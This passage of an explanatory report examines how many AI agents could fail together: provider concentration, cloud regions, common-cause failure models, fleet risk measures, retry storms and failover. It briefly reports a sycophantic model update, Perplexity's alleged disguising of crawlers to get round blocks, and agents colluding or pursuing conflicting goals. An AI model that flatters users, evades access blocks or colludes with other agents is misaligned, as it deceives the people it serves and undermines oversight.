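Agents can also lose a provider more slowly, when a contract ends. Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX was worth $1.25 billion a month and let either side leave with 90 days' notice. Later terms raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and ruled out any notice before January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, which provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

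Anthropic's other contracts are larger or much harder to cancel. The table combines figures from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) with the newer SpaceX total in UA.News's *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

| Supplier | Planned spending, $ billion | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161 | five-year leases | Mostly no |
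| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | to 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from 2027 |
| Google | at least 111 | 2026 to 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110 | 2026 to 2036 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | 31 | 2026 to 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | over 20 | not given | Not given |

Up to half the planned money could go on one family of hardware, the TPU chips that Google designs and Broadcom supplies, even though no supplier accounts for more than about 30 per cent of the total. This estimate assumes that Anthropic's leases with Broadcom are for TPUs, as they appear to be. If they are, a fault in the software that runs those chips could affect buildings with different owners.

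OpenAI's computing has also come from several suppliers, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. By October 2025 it had also announced a $300 billion, five-year partnership with Oracle and deals for 10 gigawatts of capacity with Nvidia and 6 gigawatts with AMD, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Microsoft supplies OpenAI and, from November 2026, Anthropic, so the two leading model providers share a large supplier.

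Users can reach the same model by different routes. In 2025 Anthropic made 47 per cent of its sales through the clouds of Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A hospital that uses Claude through Amazon needs Amazon's sign-in and billing systems as well as a working model, so it might lose access while a hospital that buys directly from Anthropic keeps it, or the other way round. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic and compete with it, so they have reasons to keep it running and reasons to favour their own models when chips are scarce.

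### Regions, sign-in and traffic

A provider's market share covers its whole cloud, but most faults affect only part of it. Cloud providers divide their data centres into regions, each a group of sites in one area, and design the regions to fail separately. Two hospitals that use Amazon's cloud are much more exposed to the same faults if both run their systems in the same region than if one uses Ireland and the other northern Virginia. A cloud with a quarter of the market, spread over dozens of regions, could therefore be less dangerous than one with a tenth of the market in a single region.

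Amazon's regions are not fully separate. Some controls for its worldwide services, including the part of its sign-in system that changes permissions, are in Northern Virginia, its oldest region. If that region fails, an agent running in Ireland can usually keep the permissions it already has, but its owner may be unable to add or remove any. That could matter a great deal if staff were trying to restrain a misbehaving agent.

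Sign-in services often work across clouds. A firm may use Microsoft's service to identify its staff and agents even when the agents run on Amazon's computers and use Anthropic's model. An inventory organised by cloud or by model would list this firm under Amazon or Anthropic, but would not show that a fault in Microsoft's sign-in service could stop all its agents.

Agents also depend on shared networks that carry web traffic. Companies such as Cloudflare pass requests from visitors to websites and block attacks. The hospital's model provider and its fluid supplier may both use the same network without knowing it. These companies can also decide which automated visitors to let in. Staufer and colleagues describe a dispute in which Cloudflare accused Perplexity, the maker of a browser agent, of disguising its crawlers to get round blocks. A mistaken change to the rules for automated visitors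 could shut agents out of thousands of websites without affecting human visitors.

### Signs of spreading out

There is good evidence that model providers are becoming less dependent on any one cloud. According to UA.News, Anthropic has written software to distribute work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to depend less on each supplier. It also plans to lease data-centre capacity directly, though other companies will still supply the buildings and power. These changes should make a complete outage of Claude less likely when one cloud fails. They will help less if the remaining clouds lack spare capacity, and Tom's Hardware reports that customers have consistently wanted more computing than Anthropic has. In an emergency, Anthropic could use its research capacity to serve customers, if it can switch it over quickly enough.

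New suppliers are growing fast. Nine companies that specialise in renting out AI chips were among the 40 largest clouds by the second quarter of 2026, as ITPro reported, and SpaceX reached 3 per cent of the market in its first year of selling cloud services. Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Microsoft also rents capacity from these smaller clouds and resells it, so a firm that uses both Microsoft and a smaller cloud may depend on the same data centre for both.

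Open-weight models could do more to reduce dependence on any one company. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it, and one company's outage can't stop every copy. In October 2026 IDC forecast that 60 per cent of business AI workloads would shift to open models by 2028.

That would be a sharp change from current use in the United States. In June 2026, 5.8 per cent of firms that spend on AI used platforms that give access to many open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Of these firms, 96.4 per cent also used OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp calls the measure an imperfect proxy, and it would miss a firm that runs an open model on its own server. Ramp also counts firms, whereas IDC forecasts workloads, which a few heavy users could shift quickly. Still, the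 data so far shows firms using open models alongside the two main providers and rarely in place of them.

If IDC is right, dependence on model providers would fall a good deal, but dependence on clouds might not. Amazon's AI service offered 18 managed open-weight models at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly. A hospital that switched from Claude to an open model on that service would no longer depend on Anthropic but would depend on Amazon as much as before.

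### No complete map of dependencies

Most of the information needed for a complete map of these dependencies is private. Anthropic's share prospectus lists the four kinds of chip the company uses but not how much work each one does, so outsiders can't calculate how much of Claude would keep running without Amazon or Google. Model providers also don't publish which region handles a particular customer's requests, and the region may change from one minute to the next.

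Firms often lack a full list of what their own agents depend on. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that the security company Snyk examined more than 3,000 business accounts and found that counting tools, data sources and other components as well as models gave a total about three times the number of models alone. Snyk sells security software, so it gains if firms worry about what they have missed, but the result is plausible because even the hospital's purchasing agent relies on several services besides its model.

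Without such a map, market share can overstate or understate how many agents a fault would stop. Suppose 60 of 100 hospitals run their purchasing agents on one model provider, and 45 of the 60 have a tested backup. A fault at that provider stops the agents at 15 hospitals. If 90 of the hospitals use the same sign-in service and have no substitute, a fault there stops the agents at all 90, even though the service appears in none of the market shares above.

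## Models of many agents failing at the same time

Sharing a provider can make the worst hour of the year much worse without adding to the total time lost, as in the earlier example of a hundred hospitals. Simple probability shows how much worse that hour can be for a billion agents, although realistic numbers for the formulas are hard to find.

### The same average, a much worse peak

If one billion agents are each unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time and fail independently, one million are down on average. The standard deviation is √(10⁹ × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 1,000, so the number down is almost always between 995,000 and 1,005,000. About a million agents are down at any time, but they are different agents from one day to the next, so this would not count as an outage.

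Now suppose that all billion agents rely on one provider, which is down 0.1 per cent of the time, and that nothing else fails. All the agents stop together for about 8.8 hours a year. The average number down is still one million. Each owner loses the same 8.8 hours a year in both cases, and could not tell from their own records which case they were in.

With ten equal providers that fail independently, at least one is down for about 87 hours a year, but each failure usually stops only 100 million agents. In a population this large, a correlation of only 0.01 between any two agents' failures raises the standard deviation of the number of agents down at once from 1,000 to about 3.2 million.

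Because spare capacity is limited, society may cope with the scattered failures but not with the simultaneous ones. Suppose staff and standby systems can take over 2 per cent of the agents' work at short notice. Independent failures require them to take over only 0.1 per cent, so all the work gets done. In the shared outage, 98 per cent of the work stops for 8.8 hours, a loss of about 8.6 billion agent-hours a year. Limited spare capacity can thus make collective harm exceed the sum of individual harms, which Hacker and colleagues treat as one of four marks of systemic risk, along with scale, irreversibility and complexity.

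Sharing a provider reduces downtime when a task needs every agent to work at once. Suppose a delivery needs a hospital's purchasing agent, a supplier's sales agent and a courier's booking agent at the same moment, and each is down 0.1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the delivery process is down for about 26 hours a year. If they share one provider and fail together, it is down for only 8.8 hours. Sharing a provider does harm when one agent could have stood in for another.

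### Chains of services

AWS's *Availability*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud, distinguishes between hard and soft dependencies. An application stops working when a hard dependency fails, but it can compensate for the failure of a soft one. The earlier estimate for the hospital's order multiplied the availabilities of six services, on the assumption that all six were hard dependencies and failed independently.

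That estimate assumed that every service works 99.9 per cent of the time, but a model provider may do worse. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) reported in late August that its API had been up for 99.46 per cent of the previous 90 days. An agent that needs a model at 99.5 per cent and three other services at 99.9 per cent has an availability of:

0.995 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.992

The chain is therefore down for about 70 hours a year. OpenAI reported 99.94 per cent uptime for its APIs, according to Notebookcheck's September 2026 article *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Replacing 99.5 per cent with that figure reduces the chain's downtime to about 31 hours. One quarter's uptime only weakly predicts the next quarter's, but the comparison shows that the least reliable link can account for most of the downtime.

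Published uptime may also look better than what users experience. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* that providers such as OpenAI count each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. Ten hours of reported downtime could therefore mean more than 33 hours in which some customers had trouble.

Whether the failures are independent makes only a moderate difference to a chain's downtime. The agent would lose just over 70 hours a year if the four services never failed at the same time, and about 44 if the three more reliable services failed only while the model was already down.

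Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted than these percentages suggest. If outages last an hour each, a service with 99.5 per cent availability has one about every 200 hours. A request that takes a few seconds has roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, but a task that needs the service continuously for eight hours has about a 4 per cent chance of being interrupted. An agent that has to start again could lose nearly eight hours of work, though one that saves its progress may lose little.

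### What a backup provider is worth

The earlier figure of 32 seconds a year without a working provider assumed that two providers fail independently and that each is available 99.9 per cent of the time. Reliability engineers adjust such figures for failures with a common cause, such as a power cut that affects both providers. One widely used method is Fleming's beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which is an international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

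The model divides each component's failures into independent ones and ones that stop the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the share that stop the whole group. If each provider is unavailable for a fraction q of the time, and common failures last as long as independent ones, the fraction of time that both are down is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is for common failures, and the second is for independent failures that happen to overlap. With q at 0.1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the first term is about 52.6 minutes a year and the second about 25 seconds. Both providers are therefore down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, roughly 100 times as long as if all their failures were independent.

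| Share of failures with a common cause | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 27 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At a β of 10 per cent, the backup saves almost eight hours of downtime a year, but adding a third provider saves only another 25 seconds, because the model assumes that a common failure stops all three. That assumption may be too pessimistic. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) uses the more detailed alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities for failures that stop exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If some common causes affect only two of the three providers, adding the third saves more downtime.

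The calculation also assumes that switching to the backup always works. If switching fails one time in ten, it adds about 47 minutes of downtime a year, almost as much as the common failures do. Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, points out that it can be hard to tell which side is healthy during a partial failure, so a system may switch to the broken one. He adds that the system must also be able to return to having a backup afterwards, or the protection works only once.

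Agents are also harder to switch to a backup model because their work builds on earlier steps. *ContinuityBench* (2026) examines gateways, programs that send requests to several model providers and switch when one fails. Existing gateways treat each request separately, so if only the failed provider held the conversation, the backup receives the latest message without the history. In a hospital, the backup model might be asked to "confirm the order" without having seen the order. Agent software avoids this problem if it keeps its own record and sends it with every request.

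### How much do providers fail together?

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical beta factors of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for components that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. It describes a beta factor of 5 per cent as realistic, 20 per cent as poorly separated and 50 per cent as stressed. These figures come from safety engineering, and there is no strong reason to expect AI providers to match them. Two providers that rent machines in the same building could have a beta factor well above 10 per cent.

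Even mature industries rely partly on judgement to estimate how often components fail together. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital controls in nuclear power plants, describes methods that calculate a beta factor from qualitative features of a system, using weights chosen by reliability engineers. The 2013 paper explains that judgement is needed because engineers usually know a lot about how often a component fails, but very little about how often several fail from one cause.

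The best data on outages at AI providers is old and isn't enough to tell common causes from coincidence. Chu and colleagues collected the outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had reported up to August 2024. They found no correlation between providers and suggested using one as a backup for another, but their figures leave some doubt. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one, while chance alone would produce about three. That is 24 per cent of those days, compared with about 11 per cent of all days.

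Seven days is a small sample, and a morning outage and a night outage on the same date count as the same day. OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures were more frequent on weekdays, which would create some overlap without any shared fault. The data is therefore not enough to estimate β or to show that the providers are independent.

Services from the same company are much worse backups for one another than services from different companies. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80 per cent of the time. About 72 per cent of Anthropic's incidents affected all three services, whereas only 8 per cent of OpenAI's affected all four of its services.

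It is hard to tell whether outages on 3 September 2026 had a common cause. According to Notebookcheck, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped for 78 minutes, and Grok had trouble the same day. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages* reports that nobody had demonstrated a shared failure, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of a hidden dependency. The strength of the evidence for a shared fault depends on how much of the services' reported downtime came from partial outages. If ChatGPT and Claude's website failed independently at their published rates, they would both be down for about 3 minutes in 90 days, which makes 78 minutes look like strong evidence. If all the reported downtime came from partial outages, with each minute counted as 0.3 minutes of downtime, the expected overlap would be about 31 minutes, and 78 would be much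 less surprising.

### From one agent's risk to a fleet's

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a draft monograph by Federal Reserve researchers Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, writing in their own names, applies the mathematics of bank risk to agents. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount outstanding. For a single agent, the monograph multiplies the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far the harm extends (its "blast radius").

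In a fleet of agents that share a model, each agent's harm has two parts. One comes from the agent's own bad luck, which is independent of the other agents'. The other comes from a common shock, such as a faulty model update, which affects either the whole fleet or none of it. Adding agents averages out the individual bad luck but not the common shock.

An ordinary average would miss this, so Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. If p is the probability of the common shock, M the harm it does to the average agent, m the average harm from individual bad luck, and τ the share of cases outside the worst group, then the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet is:

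Mp / (1 − τ) + m

The formula holds when the shock is no more likely than the worst group of cases, so that p is at most 1 − τ. In the monograph's example, the shock has a 3 per cent chance and does 1 unit of harm, individual bad luck adds 0.15 on average, and the worst group is 5 per cent of cases. The shock occurs in three of those five percentage points, where the harm is 1.15, and the harm in the other two is 0.15. The average harm across the worst group is therefore 0.75, more than four times the expected loss of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the common shock, the figure would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

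The same measure works for outages. Of the billion agents on one provider, an average of 2 per cent are down during the worst 5 per cent of moments, compared with 0.1 per cent if they fail independently. During the worst 0.1 per cent of moments, all of them are down. Sharing a provider therefore looks much more dangerous when the measure covers only the most extreme moments.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that reducing the risk requires limiting dependence on any single model in advance, as well as monitoring for problems. Extending their example gives an estimate of the benefit. If the fleet is split evenly between two models with independent shocks, expected shortfall falls only from 0.75 to 0.66, because a shock to at least one model is almost twice as likely. With ten models, it falls to 0.32. The expected loss is 0.18 in all three cases.

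This assumes that each alternative model is as reliable as the original. A widely used model may be safer because its developer can afford more testing. In the two-model case, each model's chance of a shock could rise from 3 to 10 per cent before expected shortfall returned to 0.75, but the expected loss would then be 0.25. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse simultaneous failures are than separate ones.

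In a separate result, checking agents' actions afterwards doesn't reduce irreversible harm, which leaves preventing the action or exposing fewer agents to the shock. A company can limit exposure by releasing a model update to a small part of the fleet first. This is a sensible precaution against faulty updates, but it doesn't protect against a power failure.

The monograph's numbers are illustrative, according to its preface. The most important number, p, is also the hardest to estimate, because an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide event or none. The theorem shows that a common shock doesn't average out, but it doesn't show that such shocks are frequent or severe.

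### Three reasons for agents to fail together

Insurers need to know why one event could produce claims on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues sort the causes into single points of failure, correlation and systemic risk.

Single points of failure include the large clouds, the main model providers and widely used applications. Faults can occur even while a service is running. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A provider can also change many businesses' risks at once by retiring a model they rely on.

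In this classification, correlation means that the same outside trigger harms otherwise independent agents. For example, a court ruling could make thousands of firms liable at once for their agents' mistakes, even if the firms share no supplier. Trout and colleagues also include weaknesses that affect nearly all models and flaws in near-universal standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. However, a protocol that almost every agent uses could equally count as a single point of failure.

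Systemic risk arises from agents' effects on one another. They may fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals or collude, and one agent's reaction can set off the next. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* shows that systemic risk could arise even if every agent ran on a different model. In its example, agents copy their peers more in bad conditions, which occur 3 per cent of the time, and expected shortfall is 0.29, compared with an expected loss of 0.17. Nagaraj and Lee call the increase in copying under stress a conjecture. Experiments on similar behaviour across models have only begun to test such ideas.

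The classification is useful mainly because the remedies differ. A second model provider helps if the first goes down, but it doesn't protect against a court ruling or a weakness that both models share. It may not help with interacting agents either. According to Trout and colleagues, attacks on universal weaknesses have so far occurred only in demonstrations, and odd behaviour among interacting agents has not yet caused catastrophic losses. Outages at single providers are the best documented of the three.

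Trout and colleagues also expect some protection because each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways. Having several families probably helps with a flaw in one model, but less with a fault in the systems around it. One Anthropic incident on 3 September lasted almost three hours and affected Mythos, Fable and three versions of Opus.

### Work that can wait

Agents' tasks differ in urgency as well as importance. AWS's guide gives typical availability targets of 99 per cent for batch processing, which allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year, and 99.999 per cent for cash machines, which allows about five minutes. An agent that sorts invoices overnight resembles batch processing, while one that approves card payments is more like a cash machine.

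The length of each interruption matters too. A yearly total of 8.8 hours could be one long outage or about 105 interruptions of five minutes. Suppose 90 per cent of the billion agents do work that can wait a day, 9 per cent do work that can wait an hour, and 1 per cent do work that can't wait at all. The single long outage harms the work of 100 million agents. Each five-minute interruption harms the work of only 10 million, but there are about 105 of them a year.

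Postponed work also has to be done eventually, and if hundreds of millions of agents resume at once, the extra load could help keep the outage going. Failures do more harm if they cluster in office hours. For an agent that works 2,000 hours a year, 8.8 hours of downtime during those hours is 0.44 per cent of its working time, more than four times the headline figure.

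## Models of how agents could prolong and spread an outage

The calculations so far assume that an outage ends when someone repairs the faulty service. But agents that repeat failed requests could prolong the outage after the repair, and agents that switch to a rival provider could overload that provider. Both precautions are sensible for a single agent but become harmful when very many agents take them at once.

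### A retry storm in numbers

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a program that calls it gets no answer within ten seconds, it sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. On a normal day nearly every first attempt succeeds, so retries add almost no load.

Then a fault stops the service for 20 seconds. In that time, 14,000 first attempts arrive, plus 7,000 second attempts from callers that gave up after ten seconds. When the fault ends, the service works normally but has 21 seconds of work in its queue. New callers give up before their answers are ready and send their requests again, while the service still spends time on the abandoned copies. Each new request therefore becomes three, so the service receives 2,100 requests a second and its queue grows by 1,100 a second. Almost no caller gets an answer in time, even though every machine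 is busy.

This is a retry storm, a flood of repeated requests that keeps a service overloaded. A five-second fault would not have caused one, because it would have left only 3,500 requests in the queue. With a wait of 3.5 seconds, no request would have timed out, and the service would have caught up in about 12 seconds.

A storm can sustain itself when:

fresh demand × attempts per request > capacity

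With three attempts per request, the queue in this example starts to shrink only when fresh demand falls below 1,000 / 3, or about 333 requests a second, which is less than half the normal level. If demand fell to 300 a second after ten minutes of the storm, spare capacity would be only 100 requests a second, and the queue would still take nearly two hours to clear unless the operators emptied it.

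Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced a retry storm on a server running open AI models. Calls arrived at 60 per cent of the server's capacity, but simulated callers tried each call up to four times, which could raise the load to 2.4 times capacity. After a 107-second surge, none of the calls made in the next 12 minutes ever got an answer. With retries switched off, normal service returned in about nine minutes.

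As in the example, the size of the backlog mattered. Callers gave up after 120 seconds. A surge that left 54 seconds of work caused no lasting trouble, but one that left 182 seconds started the loop. OpenAI's standard software library also makes three attempts by default, but it allows up to 600 seconds between pieces of an answer. With that limit, the backlog would have to reach about ten minutes to start the same loop. The experiment therefore shows that a storm is possible on an AI server, but not that one is likely.

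### Trigger, amplification and sustaining loop

A retry storm is one kind of metastable failure, an outage that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) introduced the idea with examples from years of running large systems. A trigger, such as the 20-second fault, first pushes load above capacity. Amplification then worsens the overload, as when one request becomes three. If the overload causes more amplification, the two form a loop that repairing the original fault doesn't stop. Brooker quotes the paper's view that this loop is the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same stuck state.

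*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) added that amplification can reduce capacity as well as increase load. In its example, a database can answer only 300 requests a second, but the system serves 3,000 because a cache of recent answers handles nine in ten. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests reach the database and time out. The cache refills only from successful answers, so it stays empty.

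They also proved a general version of the 333 figure: a system can't have a metastable failure if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. Above that level it is vulnerable, and whether it fails depends on how large the amplification grows before the trigger ends. Operators usually accept the risk, since staying below 333 in the example would leave two-thirds of the machines idle.

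Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by reading public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported ones, and engineers usually had to cut the load to end them. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud over a decade were metastable. The collection contains mostly failures serious enough for a public report, so it gives little evidence of how often smaller ones occur. But it shows that ordinary software can produce these failures without AI agents.

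### Predicting when a system will stay stuck

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) predicts how long a particular service will stay stuck. Its model tracks how many requests are in the service's queue and how many are waiting for a retry. Arrivals, completions, timeouts and retries change these numbers at random moments but at known average rates, which makes the model a Markov chain.

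Their main example is a system that normally receives 9.5 requests a second and can handle 10. Callers wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. In a simulation, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue still hadn't emptied ten minutes after demand returned to normal.

In this model, a system is metastable if it has at least two conditions, such as "queue empty" and "queue full", that it reaches easily from elsewhere but rarely leaves for one another. To make this precise, let e be the highest chance that the system, starting in one of these conditions, reaches another before returning to its starting point. Let r be the lowest chance that it reaches one of them from any other state before returning there. If N is the number of possible states, the system is metastable when:

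N × e / r is much smaller than 1

Alvaro and colleagues prove that this property shows up in the eigenvalues of the chain's table of rates, which describe how quickly the effect of the system's starting state fades. Two such conditions produce two eigenvalues close to zero, and the second gives an estimate of the recovery time. A full queue always empties eventually in the model, but this can take a long time. One example with two servers had a settling time of ten million seconds, almost four months.

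The simple condition can overstate how far demand must fall. In the model, cutting demand from 9.5 to 8 requests a second led to a quick recovery, even though four attempts per request would produce 32 attempts a second, far above the capacity of 10. This is probably because the queue holds only 100 requests, about ten seconds of work, so a small cut brings waits below the timeout. In the running example, 333 requests a second is therefore safe for any queue, but a service with a short queue may recover at a much higher demand.

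Queue length can matter more than spare capacity. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a service running at half its capacity. After a ten-minute surge, the service recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests, but not if it could hold 150. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is less than the callers' five-second timeout.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system's design can let it get stuck in a failed state at all. They look for a "metastable fault", a cycle of components in which each one's attempt to recover can set back the next. In a retry storm, callers retry when they don't get answers, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through its queue but spends its time on stale retries, which keeps the callers waiting.

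The paper proves that every metastable failure requires such a circle, given some assumptions about how the components behave. A system with a circle can still recover, though, if it does things in the right order. The paper also shows that a retry storm disappears if callers wait longer and longer between attempts, or if the server answers original requests before retries. The second remedy avoids the delay that longer waits add.

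Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating metastability as a kind of overload, because that describes the symptoms and misses other cases. At a large gaming platform, some servers crashed and the rest became too busy to send their regular "still working" signals. A management program put the silent servers to sleep and woke others, which took longer to start and were soon overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones recovered.

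The 2025 method gives recovery times, but it requires the rates at which requests arrive, fail and return, and its model matched simulations only after adjustment. The 2026 method can find a dangerous feedback loop without those rates, but it doesn't predict how long an outage will last. It may be more useful for agents at first, because nobody knows their rates yet, though engineers would still need to know which components affect one another.

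### How agents could differ from people

People also retry when a page fails to load, but agents can retry at several layers at once. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent asks for a price three times before giving up. Each time, a gateway makes three attempts, and a software library sends three requests for each attempt. One price check can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If every caller did this, the safe level of demand in the running example would fall from 333 a second to 37. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* explains that the retries multiply because each layer handles its own independently of the others, and that longer waits at a single layer don't prevent this.

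The figure of 27 is a maximum, which applies only if every attempt fails. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give a formula for partial failures. If each attempt fails with probability p and a layer allows n retries, the average number of attempts is:

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ

With two retries and half of all attempts failing, this comes to 1.75 per layer, or about 5.4 across three layers. Even that may be too high. In Mehan and Saluja's simulation of five services in a chain, the formula predicted that load would peak at up to 10.3 times normal during a severe fault, but it peaked at 1.34 times, mainly because full queues rejected requests. Retries still reduced the share of successful requests from 55.4 to 41.5 per cent.

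Running copies of an agent in parallel multiplies the load again. If the purchasing agent has 30 copies checking 30 suppliers' prices when the model provider fails, a single task can produce up to 810 requests. Each retry may also be more work for the provider. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) notes that a failed attempt usually stays in the agent's context, the text the model reads at every step, so the next request is longer.

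Delays can grow within a group of agents too. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a test that delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The delay grew 48-fold on average, but the median was 14-fold, so a few runs account for much of the average. A simpler workflow slowed down by little more than a second.

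A person who keeps seeing an error message will usually stop trying, but an agent with no retry limit can continue all night. Huang and colleagues note that no level of demand is completely safe without a limit on retries. Programs that fail together and all wait the same fixed time also retry together. Mehan and Saluja examined 113 retry settings in 23 Python projects and found only one that randomised its waits, while 31 per cent had no wait. These were ordinary cloud programs, so AI agents may retry more or less often.

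### When agents switch to a rival

Automatic switching could spread an outage to providers with no fault of their own. Suppose one provider has half the market and two rivals have 30 and 20 per cent. If the first fails and its users move to the rivals in proportion to their shares, each rival's load doubles, to 60 and 40 per cent of the market.

More generally, if the failed provider has a share s of the market and a fraction f of its users switch, each rival's load is multiplied by:

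1 + f × s / (1 − s)

| Failed provider's share | Rivals' load if all its users switch | Rivals' load if a third switch | Highest normal load at which rivals can absorb all the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.08 times | 80% of capacity |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 1.22 times | 60% of capacity |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.33 times | 50% of capacity |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 40% of capacity |

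The result can be much worse if users don't spread out evenly. If everyone in the example chose the smallest rival, its load would rise to 3.5 times normal.

Retries could then make the second outage outlast the first. Suppose a rival has the same capacity and normal load as the service in the running example. When its load doubles, it receives 1,400 requests a second and its queue grows by 400 a second. After 25 seconds the queue holds ten seconds of work, callers start to time out, and a retry storm begins. If the first provider then recovers and takes its users back, the rival's new requests fall to 700 a second. But with three attempts per request, the rival still receives 2,100 a second, which exceeds its capacity of 1,000, so it stays overloaded. Its own users may then switch to the first provider just as that provider is restarting.

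*ContinuityBench* describes a small case of a backup failing this way. In a stress test, 100 conversations switched at once to a Google model with a limit of 15 requests a minute. Each retried every two seconds, so together they could send 3,000 requests a minute, and the backup never became usable. The researchers, who work for a company that sells such gateways, write that longer, randomised waits solved the problem. However, their final tests left out the Google model because its limit was too low, and used Anthropic as the backup instead. At 15 a minute, 100 requests take nearly seven minutes no matter how callers time them. *FailureAtlas* (2026) lists the problem in a catalogue of failures, but its evidence comes from the same test.

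That limit applied to a free account, and paying customers can usually send far more requests. Still, the test shows that limiting each customer's requests involves a trade-off. The provider is less likely to collapse when a rival fails, but customers who switch to it can get only part of their work done.

### Defences and what they cost

The most common defence is for callers to double their waiting time after each failure and add a random amount, so that they don't all return together. This slows callers down, and short waits do little in a long overload. With three attempts and waits of one and two seconds, the service in the running example still receives 2,100 requests a second, only slightly later. The waits help only if they are long enough for the service to clear its backlog, and clearing 21,000 requests with 300 a second of spare capacity takes 70 seconds. This explains why lengthening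 waits can end a storm in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, where the waits keep growing, but may fail in programs that give up after a few seconds.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal traffic. With a 10 per cent budget, the service receives at most 770 requests a second. Even if three layers each add 10 per cent, the total is about 932, still below capacity. Zhang and Wang found that such a budget restored service on all three models they tested. But on the model they studied most closely, only about half of the calls made during the surge ever got an answer, no better than with no defence. An agent that loses one call near the end of a long task may lose all its earlier work.

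A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service after too many requests have failed. In Mehan and Saluja's simulations, breakers that opened when half the requests failed and stayed open for 30 seconds kept load close to normal. Breakers also block some requests that would have succeeded, and if many reset together, the returning load can overwhelm the service again.

The service can also shed load by refusing some requests immediately. The service in the running example would have to turn away more than half its normal customers to bring fresh requests below 333 a second. Zhang and Wang tried a milder version by limiting the server's queue to 100 calls. Service recovered quickly, but only 41 per cent of the calls from the surge got an answer, compared with 52 per cent without the limit.

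Cancelling abandoned requests did not restore service in any of Zhang and Wang's runs with retries on and no other defence. Each retry joined the back of the queue, and by the time the server started on it, the caller was typically less than half a second from giving up again. A better method was to match each retry to its original request and let the server finish the work it had started. Every call then got an answer, though nearly half of the answers to calls from the surge arrived late. This method requires every attempt at a call to carry the same identifier, which OpenAI's library didn't send by default.

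Providers can add machines too, but *RetryGuard* (2025) warns that adding them automatically during a retry storm can run up a large bill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reserving some capacity for recovery, but doesn't say how much. Reserved machines cost money even though they usually stand idle.

### Software can be made to wait

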